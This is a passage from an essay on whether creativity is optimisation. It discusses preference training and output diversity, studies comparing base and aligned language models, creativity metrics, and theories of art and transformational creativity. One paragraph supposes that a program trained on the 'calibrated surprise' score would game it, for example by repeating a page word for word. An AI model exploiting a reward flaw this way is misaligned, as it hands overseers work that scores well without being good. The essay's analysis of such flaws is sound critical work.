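new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β).

Direct preference optimisation, a popular method, uses this relation in reverse. *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method uses β ln [p(*y*)/p₀(*y*)] as the reward. Training adjusts the model until this reward is higher for the answers people preferred than for the ones they rejected, so the method needs no separate reward model.

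Suppose a request has only two possible answers. Before training, the common answer has a probability of 0.999 and the rare one has a probability of 0.001. The common answer has a reward of 1 and the rare one has a reward of 3. Training multiplies the rare answer's odds, initially 1 to 999, by e^(2/β). With β = 1, the factor is 7.4, and the rare answer's probability rises to only about 0.7%. With β = 0.25, the factor is 2,981, and the probability rises to about 75%.

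The rare idea is at first a creative surprise by Yudkowsky's definition, because it has a surprisal of 10 bits and the higher reward. Its surprisal is still 7.1 bits at β = 1, but only 0.4 bits at β = 0.25, where the idea has become the model's usual answer. Training has improved the search but made the idea unsurprising, much as happened with move 37. At β = 0.1, the common idea's probability falls to about 2 in a million. A weak penalty therefore reduces variety even when the rewards are right.

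### If raters prefer the familiar

The same training has the opposite effect if raters reward ideas they recognise, for example, if they give the common idea 3 and the rare one 1, even though the rare one is better.

| | Rare idea, if raters reward its quality | Rare idea, if raters prefer the familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| After training, β = 1 | 1 in 136 | 1 in 7,400 |
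| After training, β = 0.25 | 3 in 4 | 1 in 3 million |

A preference for familiar answers can reduce variety even when it is weaker than the preference for quality. Suppose each reward is the answer's quality plus α times the logarithm of its old probability, so that more common answers get a small bonus. The formula then raises the old probability to the power 1 + α/β. If two equally good answers start at 60% and 40%, and α is four times β, their new probabilities are 88% and 12%.

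Random errors in the rewards have a similar effect. If two answers are equally good and equally common but the reward model mistakenly scores one 0.5 higher, training with β = 0.25 makes that answer 7.4 times as likely as the other. So preference training can narrow a model's answers because the raters rank ideas badly, but errors in the reward model or a weak penalty can also narrow them when the raters' preferences are sound.

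The formula also describes an ideal result that real training may not reach. A model can learn from a rare idea only if it produces that idea during training. If training samples eight answers to a request, an idea with a probability of 0.001 per answer appears in fewer than 1% of batches, however high its reward would be.

### Base models and aligned models

A base model is trained only to predict text, and an aligned model is a base model trained further to be helpful and safe. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four aligned versions, using two model sizes (8 billion and 70 billion parameters).

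In the simplest test, each model picked a whole number from 0 to 10 at random, 1,500 times. The aligned models chose 7 far too often. By a standard statistical measure, their choices were roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base models' choices. The base models also chose 7 more than any other number, so further training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias. When the models listed ten numbers at a time, the base models' lists most often contained three repeats, as truly random lists do, but the aligned models' lists most often contained none.

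West and Potts also had the models play rock paper scissors against a program that could see their probabilities and always chose the best reply to their most likely move. A player can protect itself against such a program only by being unpredictable. In 500 games of ten rounds each, the larger base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's own aligned version won 17% and lost 67%.

Every number is an equally good answer in the first test, so the aligned models' loss of variety didn't improve their answers. Training on preferences can't be the only cause of this loss, because one of the four versions was trained only to imitate example answers and was also less random than the base model, though the difference was usually smaller than for the other three.

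The poetry test is closer to creative work. The larger base model and two aligned models wrote four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, people compared pairs from a set of fifteen poems, five by each model, and judged them separately for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. A base-model poem ranked first for originality on all four topics, but none ranked first for pleasantness. A base-model poem also ranked first for overall preference on one topic, but the base model's poems had the lowest typical rank on that measure.

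Across the poems, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. West and Potts suggest that this may explain why aligned models write pleasant poems. The correlation with originality is so close to zero that it suggests raters mostly ignored originality rather than disliked it. If a reward does not depend on originality, then under the formula original and ordinary poems of equal merit keep the same relative odds as before. A separate penalty on originality may exist, but a test with four topics and sixty poems is too small to show it.

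The result also doesn't show that the base model was more creative. People can find a poem original because it is odd, but the standard definition of creativity also requires value.

### Do all models give the same answers?

Similar answers from different models would be a wider problem, because people couldn't get variety by switching models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, then measured the cosine similarity of pairs, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

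In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, beginning "Empower Your Journey". When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept that the answers are concentrated but think the comparison exaggerates it. Jiang and colleagues had set the similarities beside those between answers to unrelated requests, which are only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to one request will be more alike than that, because they share a topic and a format. (The revised text of *Artificial Hivemind* presents the low figure only as a guide to the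 scale.)

A fairer comparison uses answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs have a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models repeat themselves, but high similarity alone doesn't prove that two answers contain the same idea.

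Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver, with some answers using several comparisons. In 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2% mentioned a river. They describe this as one dominant metaphor with a long tail of others, and argue that a better prompt could bring out the others without retraining.

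The answers varied less than the tail suggests, however, because much of it came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used the river.

Five rewordings of the request, including one that told the model to work out what most models would say and then do something else, made the answers more varied on most measures. The most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and nobody assessed the quality of the answers.

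Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so models may be copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the similarity comes from preference training, shared training data or something else. West and Potts's comparison is better evidence about the cause, because their aligned models all started from the same base model.

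In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with reward models' scores. The two agreed less well among answers of similar quality and among answers people disagreed about. The researchers conclude that reward models fail to identify when several answers are equally good.

That failure would narrow a model's answers in the way the formula predicts, but the test is weaker than it seems, because correlations usually fall when you remove most of the variation in quality. Height, for example, predicts success at basketball less well among professionals than among the public. A better test would measure how much a reward model's scores differ between answers that people rate as equal.

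### Rewarding novelty directly

Developers can reward originality if ordinary preferences neglect it. Ismayilzada and colleagues gathered more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 creativity tests, with a creativity rating for each response. They matched higher-rated responses with lower-rated ones to make about 42,000 pairs, then trained two small models on the pairs with direct preference optimisation.

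Their addition was to give some pairs more influence than others. They scored each preferred response for four qualities:

- diversity, its average distance in meaning from other preferred responses to the same prompt;
- novelty, how unusual its mixture of words is compared with those responses;
- surprise, how improbable another language model finds it;
- quality, the score from an existing reward model.

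They then multiplied the pair's effect on training by a weighted sum of these scores. Unlike Simonton's multiplication, a sum means that a response with a quality score of zero can still have a large effect. The risk is smaller here because people had already judged the response to be the more creative of the two.

The trained models produced more novel, diverse and surprising answers than the originals or GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. This result is partly circular, because the researchers used the same measures in training and testing. They also collected 320 human comparisons on a sentence-completion task. The version rewarded for novelty, diversity and surprise beat every model it was compared with, and adding the quality score made it slightly less successful. But each of the twenty pairs of models got only about sixteen comparisons.

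Ordinary preference training on the same data, with no added scores, also beat the existing models on the automatic measures. I think this is the most useful result, because it suggests that preference training doesn't have to make models dull. The quality people are asked to rate matters a great deal, and these raters judged creativity instead of general appeal. However, the researchers noticed that the change made their models more likely to produce toxic answers, even when nobody had asked for them.

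In *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models*, Song and Elgammal (2026) tested training an image model with novelty as the only reward. They sampled 5,000 outputs for a subject such as "vehicle", fitted a bell curve to them, and trained the model to produce pictures that were improbable under that curve. Normally they also keep the picture close to the meaning of the prompt and use another model to check every 25 steps whether it still shows the subject.

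Five trials with the subject "alien" tested the effect of improbability alone, with both safeguards switched off. People's ratings for creativity rose to about 4 out of 5 as the pictures became stranger, then fell to 0 as training continued. One would expect this pattern if creativity requires both a low rank in the search ordering and some value. But the trials covered only one subject, and an alien can change a good deal before people stop recognising it.

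Even with the safeguards, some trials kept producing pictures that were rare, recognisable and ugly, so Song and Elgammal added a way to mark a region as undesirable and push later trials away from it. As with the chess puzzles, people had to supply part of the preference ordering after seeing what the search produced.

### One attempt or many?

Human taste matters less when a computer can check the answers. In mathematics and programming, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this training helps the model find new solutions or only makes it quicker to produce ones it could already reach.

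They often test this by counting a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model has a 30% chance per attempt of solving an easy problem and a 1% chance of solving a hard one, and training changes these chances to 90% and 0.01%. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 45% of the problems on average and the base model 15.5%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model solves 96% on average and the trained model 51%, because a 1% chance per attempt gives the base model a 92% chance of solving the hard problem at least once.

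In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues reported that trained models outperformed their base models when given few attempts at each problem, but that the base models overtook them when given many. They concluded that training had mostly made solutions the base model could already produce more likely, while narrowing the range of problems a model could solve. Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025), after training a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt.

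The formula for preference training helps explain the first result. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ideal training multiplies the odds of success on every problem by e^(1/β). At β = 0.25, a 1% chance becomes 36%. The chance of success doesn't fall on any problem, so the trained model should do at least as well as the original for any number of attempts. A model that does worse has therefore not been trained ideally. A likely reason is that training never sampled a right answer to the hardest problems, while changes that helped with other problems made those answers even rarer.

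Counting a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeds can also overstate a base model's ability. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 23% chance of finding it within 256 attempts. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer would remove the advantage from guessing, and proof checkers do this automatically.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the base model has a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right. It will find the whole solution once in 10 billion attempts on average. If training on easier problems raises the chance of each step to 90%, the model will succeed in about 35% of attempts. Training only made the model more likely to take steps it could already take, but without that training nobody would ever have seen the solution.

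The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that AI systems can reach solutions no person had found. They don't settle this dispute, because that would require comparing each system with its own base model, with the base model given the same tools and far more attempts. The dispute matters less in practice than it seems to, because a base model that needs 10 billion attempts to find a solution doesn't have that solution in any useful sense.

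### Can a computer score creativity?

Stories and research ideas have no equivalent of a proof checker, so developers who want to reward creativity need another way to measure it. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested four automatic measures on film plots, solutions to practical problems, and research papers. Each set contained examples labelled creative and others labelled uncreative.

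The first measure, the Creativity Index, checks how many of a text's phrases already appear on the web. It separated the plots well: those written by people averaged 0.72 and those by language models 0.53. But unconventional solutions scored 0.76 and conventional ones 0.75, and accepted and rejected papers both scored 0.71. Because the index measures only phrasing, it can miss an original idea written in ordinary phrases.

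The second, perplexity, is 2 raised to the power of a text's average surprisal per word or part of a word. Ismayilzada and colleagues based their surprise score on the same idea. Lu and colleagues found that perplexity hardly distinguished the two groups in any field, and that the uncreative plots and solutions scored slightly higher. Perplexity can be as high for a clumsy sentence as for a brilliant one. The third measure is based on repeated patterns of grammar, such as "her life takes a turn when she meets", and it too worked mainly for the plots.

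The fourth was a language model acting as a judge. A plot counted as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. By that rule, the judge was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. A similar test on papers gave 54%. Changing "conventional" to "unconventional" in the question reversed about a fifth of the judge's verdicts on the practical solutions.

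The judge was better at rating plots than its pass/fail results suggest. Only three of the 300 plots passed the strict test, all written by people. The judge's average score was 2.69 for human plots and 2.02 for machine-written ones. If the scores are normally distributed, the judge would score a random human plot above a random machine-written one about three times in four. Its ranking of plots was therefore useful, although the pass mark was badly placed. For papers, neither the ranking nor the pass mark was useful, since the averages were 2.84 and 2.85. The judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so its failures are weak evidence about what current models can do.

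The labels are also a problem. Lu and colleagues counted every human plot as creative and every machine-written one as uncreative, and used a conference's decisions to label the papers. Annotators who compared a sample of pairs agreed with the labels 73% of the time, so some of the measures' apparent errors may be errors in the labels. The study is good evidence that none of these measures works everywhere, but it can't show how well a perfect measure would do.

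Yang and Tuzhilin (2026), in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, propose a score that multiplies newness, value and surprise, each weighted according to the field. They report that it captures creative patterns in chess moves and paintings. But someone still has to decide how to measure each quality in each field, which is most of the difficulty.

For example, they say that a keyboard with rearranged letters may be new and useful but can't be creative, because everyone knows the letters can be rearranged. Yet 26 letters have about 4 × 10²⁶ arrangements, and knowing that they exist doesn't tell you which one would let people type twice as fast. Whether such a keyboard is surprising depends on whether you consider the general idea of rearranging the letters or that particular arrangement.

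### Improbable but forced

The most ambitious recent proposal would get both halves of Yudkowsky's definition from a single quantity. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, argue that an excellent choice in a story is improbable in general but almost forced once you know everything it has to satisfy, including the characters, the plot, the style and the theme. If X is the choice and Y is the full set of constraints, they measure quality by

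I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

H(X) is the entropy of the choice before you know the constraints, and H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains afterwards. Random words and clichés both score close to zero, random words because they are just as unpredictable once you know the constraints, and clichés because they were predictable from the start.

Their main example comes from the film *L.A. Confidential*. A detective insults a woman in a bar because he takes her for a prostitute who has had surgery to look like a film star, but she is the star. Few viewers expect this, but in hindsight the mistake seems almost inevitable, because the film has already shown that such prostitutes exist, that the detective knows nothing about Hollywood, and that his partner, who recognises her, enjoys a spectacle.

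This account of why good surprises feel right is attractive, and it would support the view that creativity is a kind of optimisation. A writer would search for the rare choice that meets every constraint. If each of four independent constraints rules out 80% of the possibilities, only 0.16% meet all four.

To test the idea, Zou and Xu took twenty passages of fiction in English and Chinese. An experienced writer on their team made a worse version of each, replacing specific choices with formulaic ones. They used a small language model to measure the average surprisal of each passage with and without the text that came before it. In all twenty pairs, the earlier text reduced surprisal more for the original. The average reduction was 0.69 bits per token (a word or part of a word) for the originals and 0.32 for the worse versions.

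Twenty out of twenty is a strong result, but it supports a narrower claim than theirs, namely that good passages depend more on what came before them than deliberately generic rewrites do. The rewriter knew what the theory predicted and had removed the kind of detail that ties a passage to its story.

The measurements give little support to either half of the phrase "improbable but forced". Without the earlier text, the original passages were less surprising than the worse versions in ten of the twenty pairs, so they were not generally more improbable. With the earlier text, they still had 2.9 to 4.6 bits of surprisal per word or part of a word. That is like choosing among roughly 7 to 24 equally likely options, so they were far from forced. Zou and Xu could reply that earlier text is only a crude substitute for the full constraints, and a small model a poor substitute for an ideal reader.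 Both points are fair, but they leave the stronger claim untested.

The mathematics also doesn't guarantee that a forced choice is improbable. Zou and Xu argue that H(X) rises automatically as the constraints leave fewer possibilities, but the last remaining possibility may be the one everybody expected. After "once upon a", the word "time" is nearly forced and not at all surprising. The argument works only if the constraints tend to rule out common choices, and whether they do depends on the story.

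A program trained to maximise the score Zou and Xu calculated could easily exploit a flaw in it. If a novelist repeats the previous page word for word, the repeated page is as surprising as any other on its own but almost perfectly predictable after the earlier text, so it would get an excellent score. A human editor would notice at once, because one constraint on a good novel is that it doesn't repeat a page for no reason. Zou and Xu's full set of constraints would presumably include that too, but then the formula relies on somebody having already specified what makes a novel good.

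## Silent music and blank canvases: art that changes what counts as good

Before anyone can write a formula for good writing, someone must define what good writing is, and some artists seem to reject every existing definition of what is good. They hang blank canvases, exhibit rubbish, or sit at a piano without playing it. If such works are creative and the artists aren't aiming at anything, creativity doesn't need a preference ordering.

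### The masterpiece nobody hears about

Yudkowsky answers in *Lawful Creativity* with a series of bolder and bolder artworks. A blank canvas is tame by now, he writes, because it still has a frame and hangs on a wall. So an artist offers a heap of garbage, then somebody else's heap of garbage, then the dust on his desk, then a piece of performance art that he never performed. Yudkowsky thinks the artist could probably still get a grant. Finally, the artist tells nobody about the unperformed piece, so no critic will ever praise it, even though it breaks every rule.

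Yudkowsky concludes that modern art always had an unspoken rule that sophisticated critics must be able to praise a work's boldness with a straight face. He says a realistic landscape would also fail, because it would please people with no training.

The last step of the series proves less than it seems to. Nobody can judge an unknown work by any standard. A mathematician who keeps a proof to herself gets no praise either, but it doesn't follow that mathematicians are really aiming at praise. When critics do praise a work, they may have noticed something good in it. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Yudkowsky needs the second answer to hold for art, so that works are good because critics praise them, and he gives little reason to accept it.

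Several readers thought he had picked the wrong target. One said that all four exhibitions they had recently seen at San Francisco's museum of modern art would delight a novice. Another mentioned a painting by Al Held, a white canvas with one black triangle at the top edge and one at the bottom. It doesn't look like much until you learn that its title is *The Big N* and see a letter too large for the canvas.

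The museum visitor also defended 4′33″, which John Cage wrote in 1952. The performer plays nothing for four minutes and thirty-three seconds, so the audience hears the other sounds in the room. The visitor admitted that the instructions read like a stunt, but said that experiencing the piece "gave me a new understanding of the process of listening". Yudkowsky had compared good art to an archer hitting a very narrow target, and the visitor thought Cage had hit one.

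These answers count against the claim that critics' praise is the target, but they support his more general claim, because each is about something the works do well, such as delighting people or changing how they listen. One reader took the essay from the start to mean that modern artists aim at a narrow target that isn't the one you would first expect.

In a 1948 lecture, Cage described a piece of uninterrupted silence, three or four and a half minutes long, that he wanted to sell to a company that supplied background music. He could therefore have said in advance roughly what he was after, but he couldn't count on an audience that wanted it, and some of the first listeners to 4′33″ walked out.

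### A target that appears only with the work

The readers' criteria might still have come after the works. If nobody had valued that kind of listening before 4′33″, then no ordering that put the piece near the top existed to guide Cage while he was writing it. Kant similarly thought, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a work of genius sets a new standard of value, from which lesser artists then extract rules.

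The philosopher Vincent Tomas gave the objection its best-known image in the 1950s. Jack Glickman (1976) quotes him at length in *Creativity in the Arts* in order to disagree with him. A rifleman knows what he wants to hit and how to aim at it, Tomas wrote, but the creative artist "does not initially know what his target is". Tomas thought the artist still feels that the work is heading somewhere, and whenever he goes wrong he feels a kick and tries something else. Tomas called this critical control. 村山 (2023), in *意図を明確化するとはどういうことか* (roughly, *What It Means to Clarify an Intention*), similarly contrasts artists, who clarify their intentions as they work, with people stopping a cab or shooting at a target, who don't.

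R. G. Collingwood, an English philosopher, had already separated art from craft in *The Principles of Art* (1938). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood's Aesthetics* lists six typical marks of a craft, including distinctions between means and ends and between planning and execution. A carpenter can plan a table before building it, but a poet who has fully planned a poem has already composed it. On Collingwood's account, the poet starts with a feeling she can't identify and finds out what it is by writing the poem. He knew that an opera takes much planning and technique, but he denied that these make it art.

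The philosopher Berys Gaut says that a person who sets out to act creatively must be partly ignorant of the end, the means, or both. Ignorance of the means alone is not a problem for Yudkowsky. The inventor of the motor car, for example, knew the end, a vehicle that gets somewhere, but not the means. Tomas's artist is the harder case for Yudkowsky because he knows neither.

### Comparing without knowing the best

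A preference ordering can guide someone who doesn't know which option ranks highest. An optician shows a patient two lenses, asks which is clearer, swaps the worse one for another, and asks again. With sixteen lenses, fifteen comparisons are enough to find the best. The patient's preferences determine the result even though she couldn't have stated her prescription.

Tomas's kicks seem to work the same way, since the artist learns from each kick that one version is worse than another would be. An artist with critical control therefore uses a preference ordering, though he cannot write it down. Collingwood's theory also contains a test of success, because he says expressing an emotion leaves the mind "lightened and eased".

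But the patient's eyes didn't change during the test, and the lenses could have come in any order without changing the result. A poet may be different. Her first line limits her choices for the second, and by the tenth she may be judging lines by standards she formed while writing the first nine. If she had started with another line, she might have written a different poem, formed a different idea of what a poem should be, and been just as satisfied. Each of her choices would follow a preference ordering, but that ordering would come partly from writing the poem.

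Collingwood may have held the more radical view that there is nothing to rank versions of a poem by. He thought that the emotion a work expresses is individual, and that the work embodies it rather than describing it. If each version embodies its own emotion, the versions aren't competing to express the same thing. This is hard to reconcile with revision, because poets cross out lines that are wrong, which would make little sense if every draft succeeded on its own terms.

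Glickman doubts that kicks explain creativity. He says that two artists may both feel their way forward and only one may be creative, since plenty of artists have gone wrong without feeling any kick. Other works were made in a single burst, without correction. Tomas answered that an author need only reread such a work calmly later and judge it adequate, as he supposed Nietzsche did with *Zarathustra*. Glickman finds this paradoxical, because the book is the same whether or not Nietzsche reread it.

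He himself thinks "create" is a verb like "win", which reports a result and not an activity. People find out whether a painting is creative by comparing it with earlier paintings the artist could reasonably have known. On this view, a creative work must rank high in some ordering when people judge it, but that ordering need not have existed while the artist was working. This supports Yudkowsky's claim about what makes a result creative, but not the idea that creating is a kind of optimising.

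It also doesn't explain the artist's success. Most possible changes to a good poem make it worse, so somebody who often writes good new poems must have some way of choosing. This may be true even when a poem arrives in one burst. Training built much of KataGo's judgement into the order in which it searches moves, and years of writing could similarly build a poet's judgement into which words come to mind first.

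### Changing the rules of a space

Boden's idea of transformational creativity, in which somebody changes the rules of a style of thinking (a "conceptual space"), makes the question clearer. The chemist August Kekulé dropped the assumption that a molecule must form an open chain and proposed a ring for benzene. The ring broke a rule about structures, but chemists could still judge structures by how well they fitted the evidence. Schoenberg's atonal music is less straightforward, because many listeners who kept their old standards thought it was bad.

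The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins turned Boden's theory into mathematics in 2006 and revised the result in 2019. Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes*, set out a later version of his framework. It starts from a universe that contains every possible idea and adds three sets of rules:

- **Rules for the space** score how acceptable each idea is. The ideas that score above a threshold make up the conceptual space.
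- **Rules for traversal** take the ideas reached so far and produce the next ones.
- **Rules for evaluation** score how valuable each idea is.

Traversal is close to a search ordering, and evaluation is close to a preference ordering. Boden described a conceptual space as a way of thinking that some social group knows and values, so in her version belonging to the space already implies some value. Wiggins separates membership from value, which lets him describe a style full of worthless works, or a good work that belongs to no existing style.

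The framework distinguishes several ways to fail. If a composer's method never reaches the good pieces in her style, she needs a new method. If the style contains no good pieces, she needs a new style. If nothing in the universe available to her is good by her standard, Wiggins calls her situation hopeless. Her method may also take her outside the style by accident, for instance to a piece that ends in the wrong key. He calls a set of such accidents perfect if all are valuable, productive if some are, and pointless if none are. A valuable accident gives her a reason to change the rule it broke.

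Wiggins then argues that transformation is exploration one level up, where each candidate is a whole system made up of a space, a method of traversing it and a standard of evaluation. A searcher moves from system to system as the composer moves from piece to piece. Further levels are possible above that.

If this is right, transformation is not a separate kind of process, and ideas that seemed impossible are only remote candidates in a larger search. That favours Yudkowsky's view. But the higher search needs a way to rank its candidates. Wiggins suggests keeping the original standard and counting a change as valuable if it makes available new ideas that rate highly by that standard. Kekulé's ring passes this test easily. However, a new standard can pass only as a means to ideas that rate highly by the old one. In the hopeless case, only a new standard would help, but finding one wouldn't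 count as valuable under this test.

### What ranks the standards?

Suppose a composer adopts a standard that rates silence highly. Her new music is worthless by her old standard and excellent by the new one, but traffic noise would also be excellent by a standard that rated only traffic noise highly. We could use a higher standard to choose between her old and new ones, but someone could then ask what makes that standard the right one.

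This regress can end at a standard that never changes. Yudkowsky's chain of intentions, from using horses to buying food, ends with staying alive, and an artist's might end with giving people experiences worth having. 4′33″ would then be a new way of doing that, and the museum visitor's praise fits this description well. But a standard broad enough to cover both Cage and grand opera hardly helps a composer decide what to write.

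The regress can also end without a highest standard. A hypothetical listener scores music on its melody and on how interesting its sounds are, and enjoys any piece whose weighted average is at least 5. Melody counts for 90% of the score at first, but its weight drops each time she enjoys an unfamiliar piece, first to 50% and then to 10%.

| Piece | Melody | Sound | Score at 90% melody | Score at 50% | Score at 10% |
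|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd sounds with a tune | 5 | 9 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| Hardly any tune | 2 | 9 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| Silence and the sounds of the room | 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 8.1 |

If she meets the pieces in this order, she enjoys each one by the standard she has at the time. The last piece would have scored 0.9 by her first standard. She never ranked one standard against another. Enjoying a piece changed her taste, as the pictures on Picbreeder may have changed what its users wanted to breed next. No single ordering explains the whole sequence, even though each choice follows an ordering.

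Yudkowsky would say that we still lack a criterion that makes the change in her taste an improvement. The listener would reply that she used to overlook what was good about quiet sounds. Somebody whose taste had drifted towards advertising jingles might say much the same, so her word isn't enough. John Stuart Mill proposed comparing pleasures by asking people who know both. That helps a little here, but people who worked hard to acquire a taste have a reason to overrate it.

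Carse's *Finite and Infinite Games*, which prompted one reader's doubts about describing creativity as optimisation, suggests another point at which that description might stop applying. People play an infinite game in order to keep playing, and they change its rules when a win threatens to end it. The reader accepted that shocking the critics might be a game people can win, but hesitated to say the same of the wider process that produced modern art.

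Carse's description of infinite games gives a way to judge a rule change, which is whether play can continue afterwards. The first blank canvas gave other artists something to respond to, but the hundredth probably didn't. So it makes some sense to talk of doing better or worse at an infinite game. The standard is very loose, though, because a great many different changes would keep people making art.

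### What the formal versions add

Lahikainen and colleagues connect Wiggins's framework to Markov decision processes, a standard way of modelling agents that learn from rewards. Such a process consists of states, actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward for each step. The agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. The researchers found eleven things that could count as an "idea" in this model and worked out three of them.

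Whether an agent can change its conceptual space turns out to depend on that choice. If ideas are states, the space is the set of all states, and the agent can't change it. The agent can still be transformationally creative by adopting a policy that leads to new and valuable states, because Wiggins also counts a change in the method of traversal as a transformation. If ideas are steps from one state to another, a step's acceptability is

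(probability that the policy takes the action) × (probability that the action leads to the new state),

and the space contains the steps above some threshold. The agent can then change the space by changing its policy.

Suppose a program's policy raised the probability of Move 37 from AlphaGo's 1 in 10,000 to KataGo's 25%, and the threshold for belonging to the conceptual space was 1%. On the first reading, the program changed only its method of traversal, because the rules of Go always allowed the resulting position. On the second, the program also changed the space itself, because the move entered it. On this reading, Boden's distinction between improbable and impossible ideas depends on where somebody sets the threshold. That fits Yudkowsky's definition, because a low place in a search ordering is also a matter of degree.

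The mapping doesn't cover an artist who changes what counts as good, because the agent cannot alter its rewards. Lahikainen and colleagues describe earlier work by Colin and others in which the measure of success can change too. But each new measure is judged at a higher level by how well it helps to solve the problem at hand, and that standard stays fixed.

The model separates rewards from the agent's estimates of how much reward a state will lead to. An agent can revise its estimates a great deal while the rewards stay the same. Some apparent changes of taste may only be changes in these estimates. For example, a listener who comes to love 4′33″ may have learned that silence offers something she had always enjoyed.

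*Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso, 2024) treats transformation as learning. In its example, a customer in a record shop names songs that belong to "grey music", a genre the assistant has never heard of. After each song, the assistant may revise his hypothesis about what the genre includes, and the song is transformative if he does. The song doesn't have to be new to him, because if his hypothesis depends on how many songs he has heard, a repeated song will also change it. A new song won't be transformative if the assistant is too stubborn to ever change his mind.

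The definition doesn't include value, so a song that makes the assistant's hypothesis worse is as transformative as one that improves it. The customer also knows from the start what grey music is. Like the optician's patient, the assistant can approach a target he couldn't describe because the target already exists. In the case Tomas had in mind, there may be no customer.

The most recent of these theories is about science. In *Transformational Creativity in Science*, Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025) represent a field as a network in which rules depend on other rules and ultimately on axioms, which depend on nothing. In Euclid's geometry, for instance, the fact that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees depends on the axiom about parallel lines. Schapiro and colleagues measure a rule's transformative potential by the number of rules that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

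They prove that an axiom always has the greatest potential. If rule R depends on U, then U has at least one more dependent than R, because R and everything that depends on R also depend on U. Repeating this step eventually leads to an axiom. Not every axiom is more important than every rule, though, because an axiom that nothing else uses has a potential of zero.

The theorem explains why changing a basic assumption can have such large effects, but it doesn't rank the possible changes. In music, rules about melody, rhythm and technique depend on the assumption that performers produce the sounds. Cage's piece disrupts all of these rules, but so would a requirement that all music be too high for humans to hear. Schapiro and colleagues leave the criteria for a good change to future historical research.

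### Uses that nobody can list

All these theories assume that somebody could, in principle, specify the possibilities in advance. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman denied this in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They argue that nobody can list every use of a screwdriver. It can drive a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and it will gain more uses as people invent things to use it on. The uses also lack the natural order that whole numbers have, so no procedure can work through them one after another.

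Kauffman often illustrates the point with a story about the first tractors. The engine was so heavy that it broke every chassis engineers mounted it on, until somebody noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to serve as the chassis. A list of the block's uses written beforehand would probably have left that one out.

If they are right, Wiggins can't simply assume a universe of all possible ideas, and Espírito Santo and colleagues can't define a conceptual space as a set that a program could list. But the claim that uses can't be listed is too strong. Any use that people can describe takes a finite number of letters, so a computer could in principle print it, along with the remark about engine blocks, by printing every string of letters in order of length. The argument still holds as a point about recognising uses, because the remark would be lost among gibberish, and a suggestion such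 as "prop up your phone with it" would have meant nothing useful to a reader in 1900.

The claim about order matters less for Yudkowsky's definition. Uses may have no natural sequence, but people can still compare how well they serve a purpose. A screwdriver is better than a teaspoon for opening a tin of paint, and once somebody had suggested the block, the engineers could see that it was better than another broken chassis. A creative surprise requires only that comparison and an idea that was unlikely to occur. The evolutionary programs that bred walking robots had no list of gaits either, and they still steered towards faster ones.

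### An ordering for every choice

The reply that an artist's preference ordering can be implicit makes the thesis easier to defend, but may also make it empty. Suppose a painter throws away her canvas and exhibits the rag she cleaned her brushes with. Her choice is optimal under an ordering that scores the rag 1 and everything else 0. We can construct an ordering like this for any choice, so finding one that fits hers doesn't explain how she made it.

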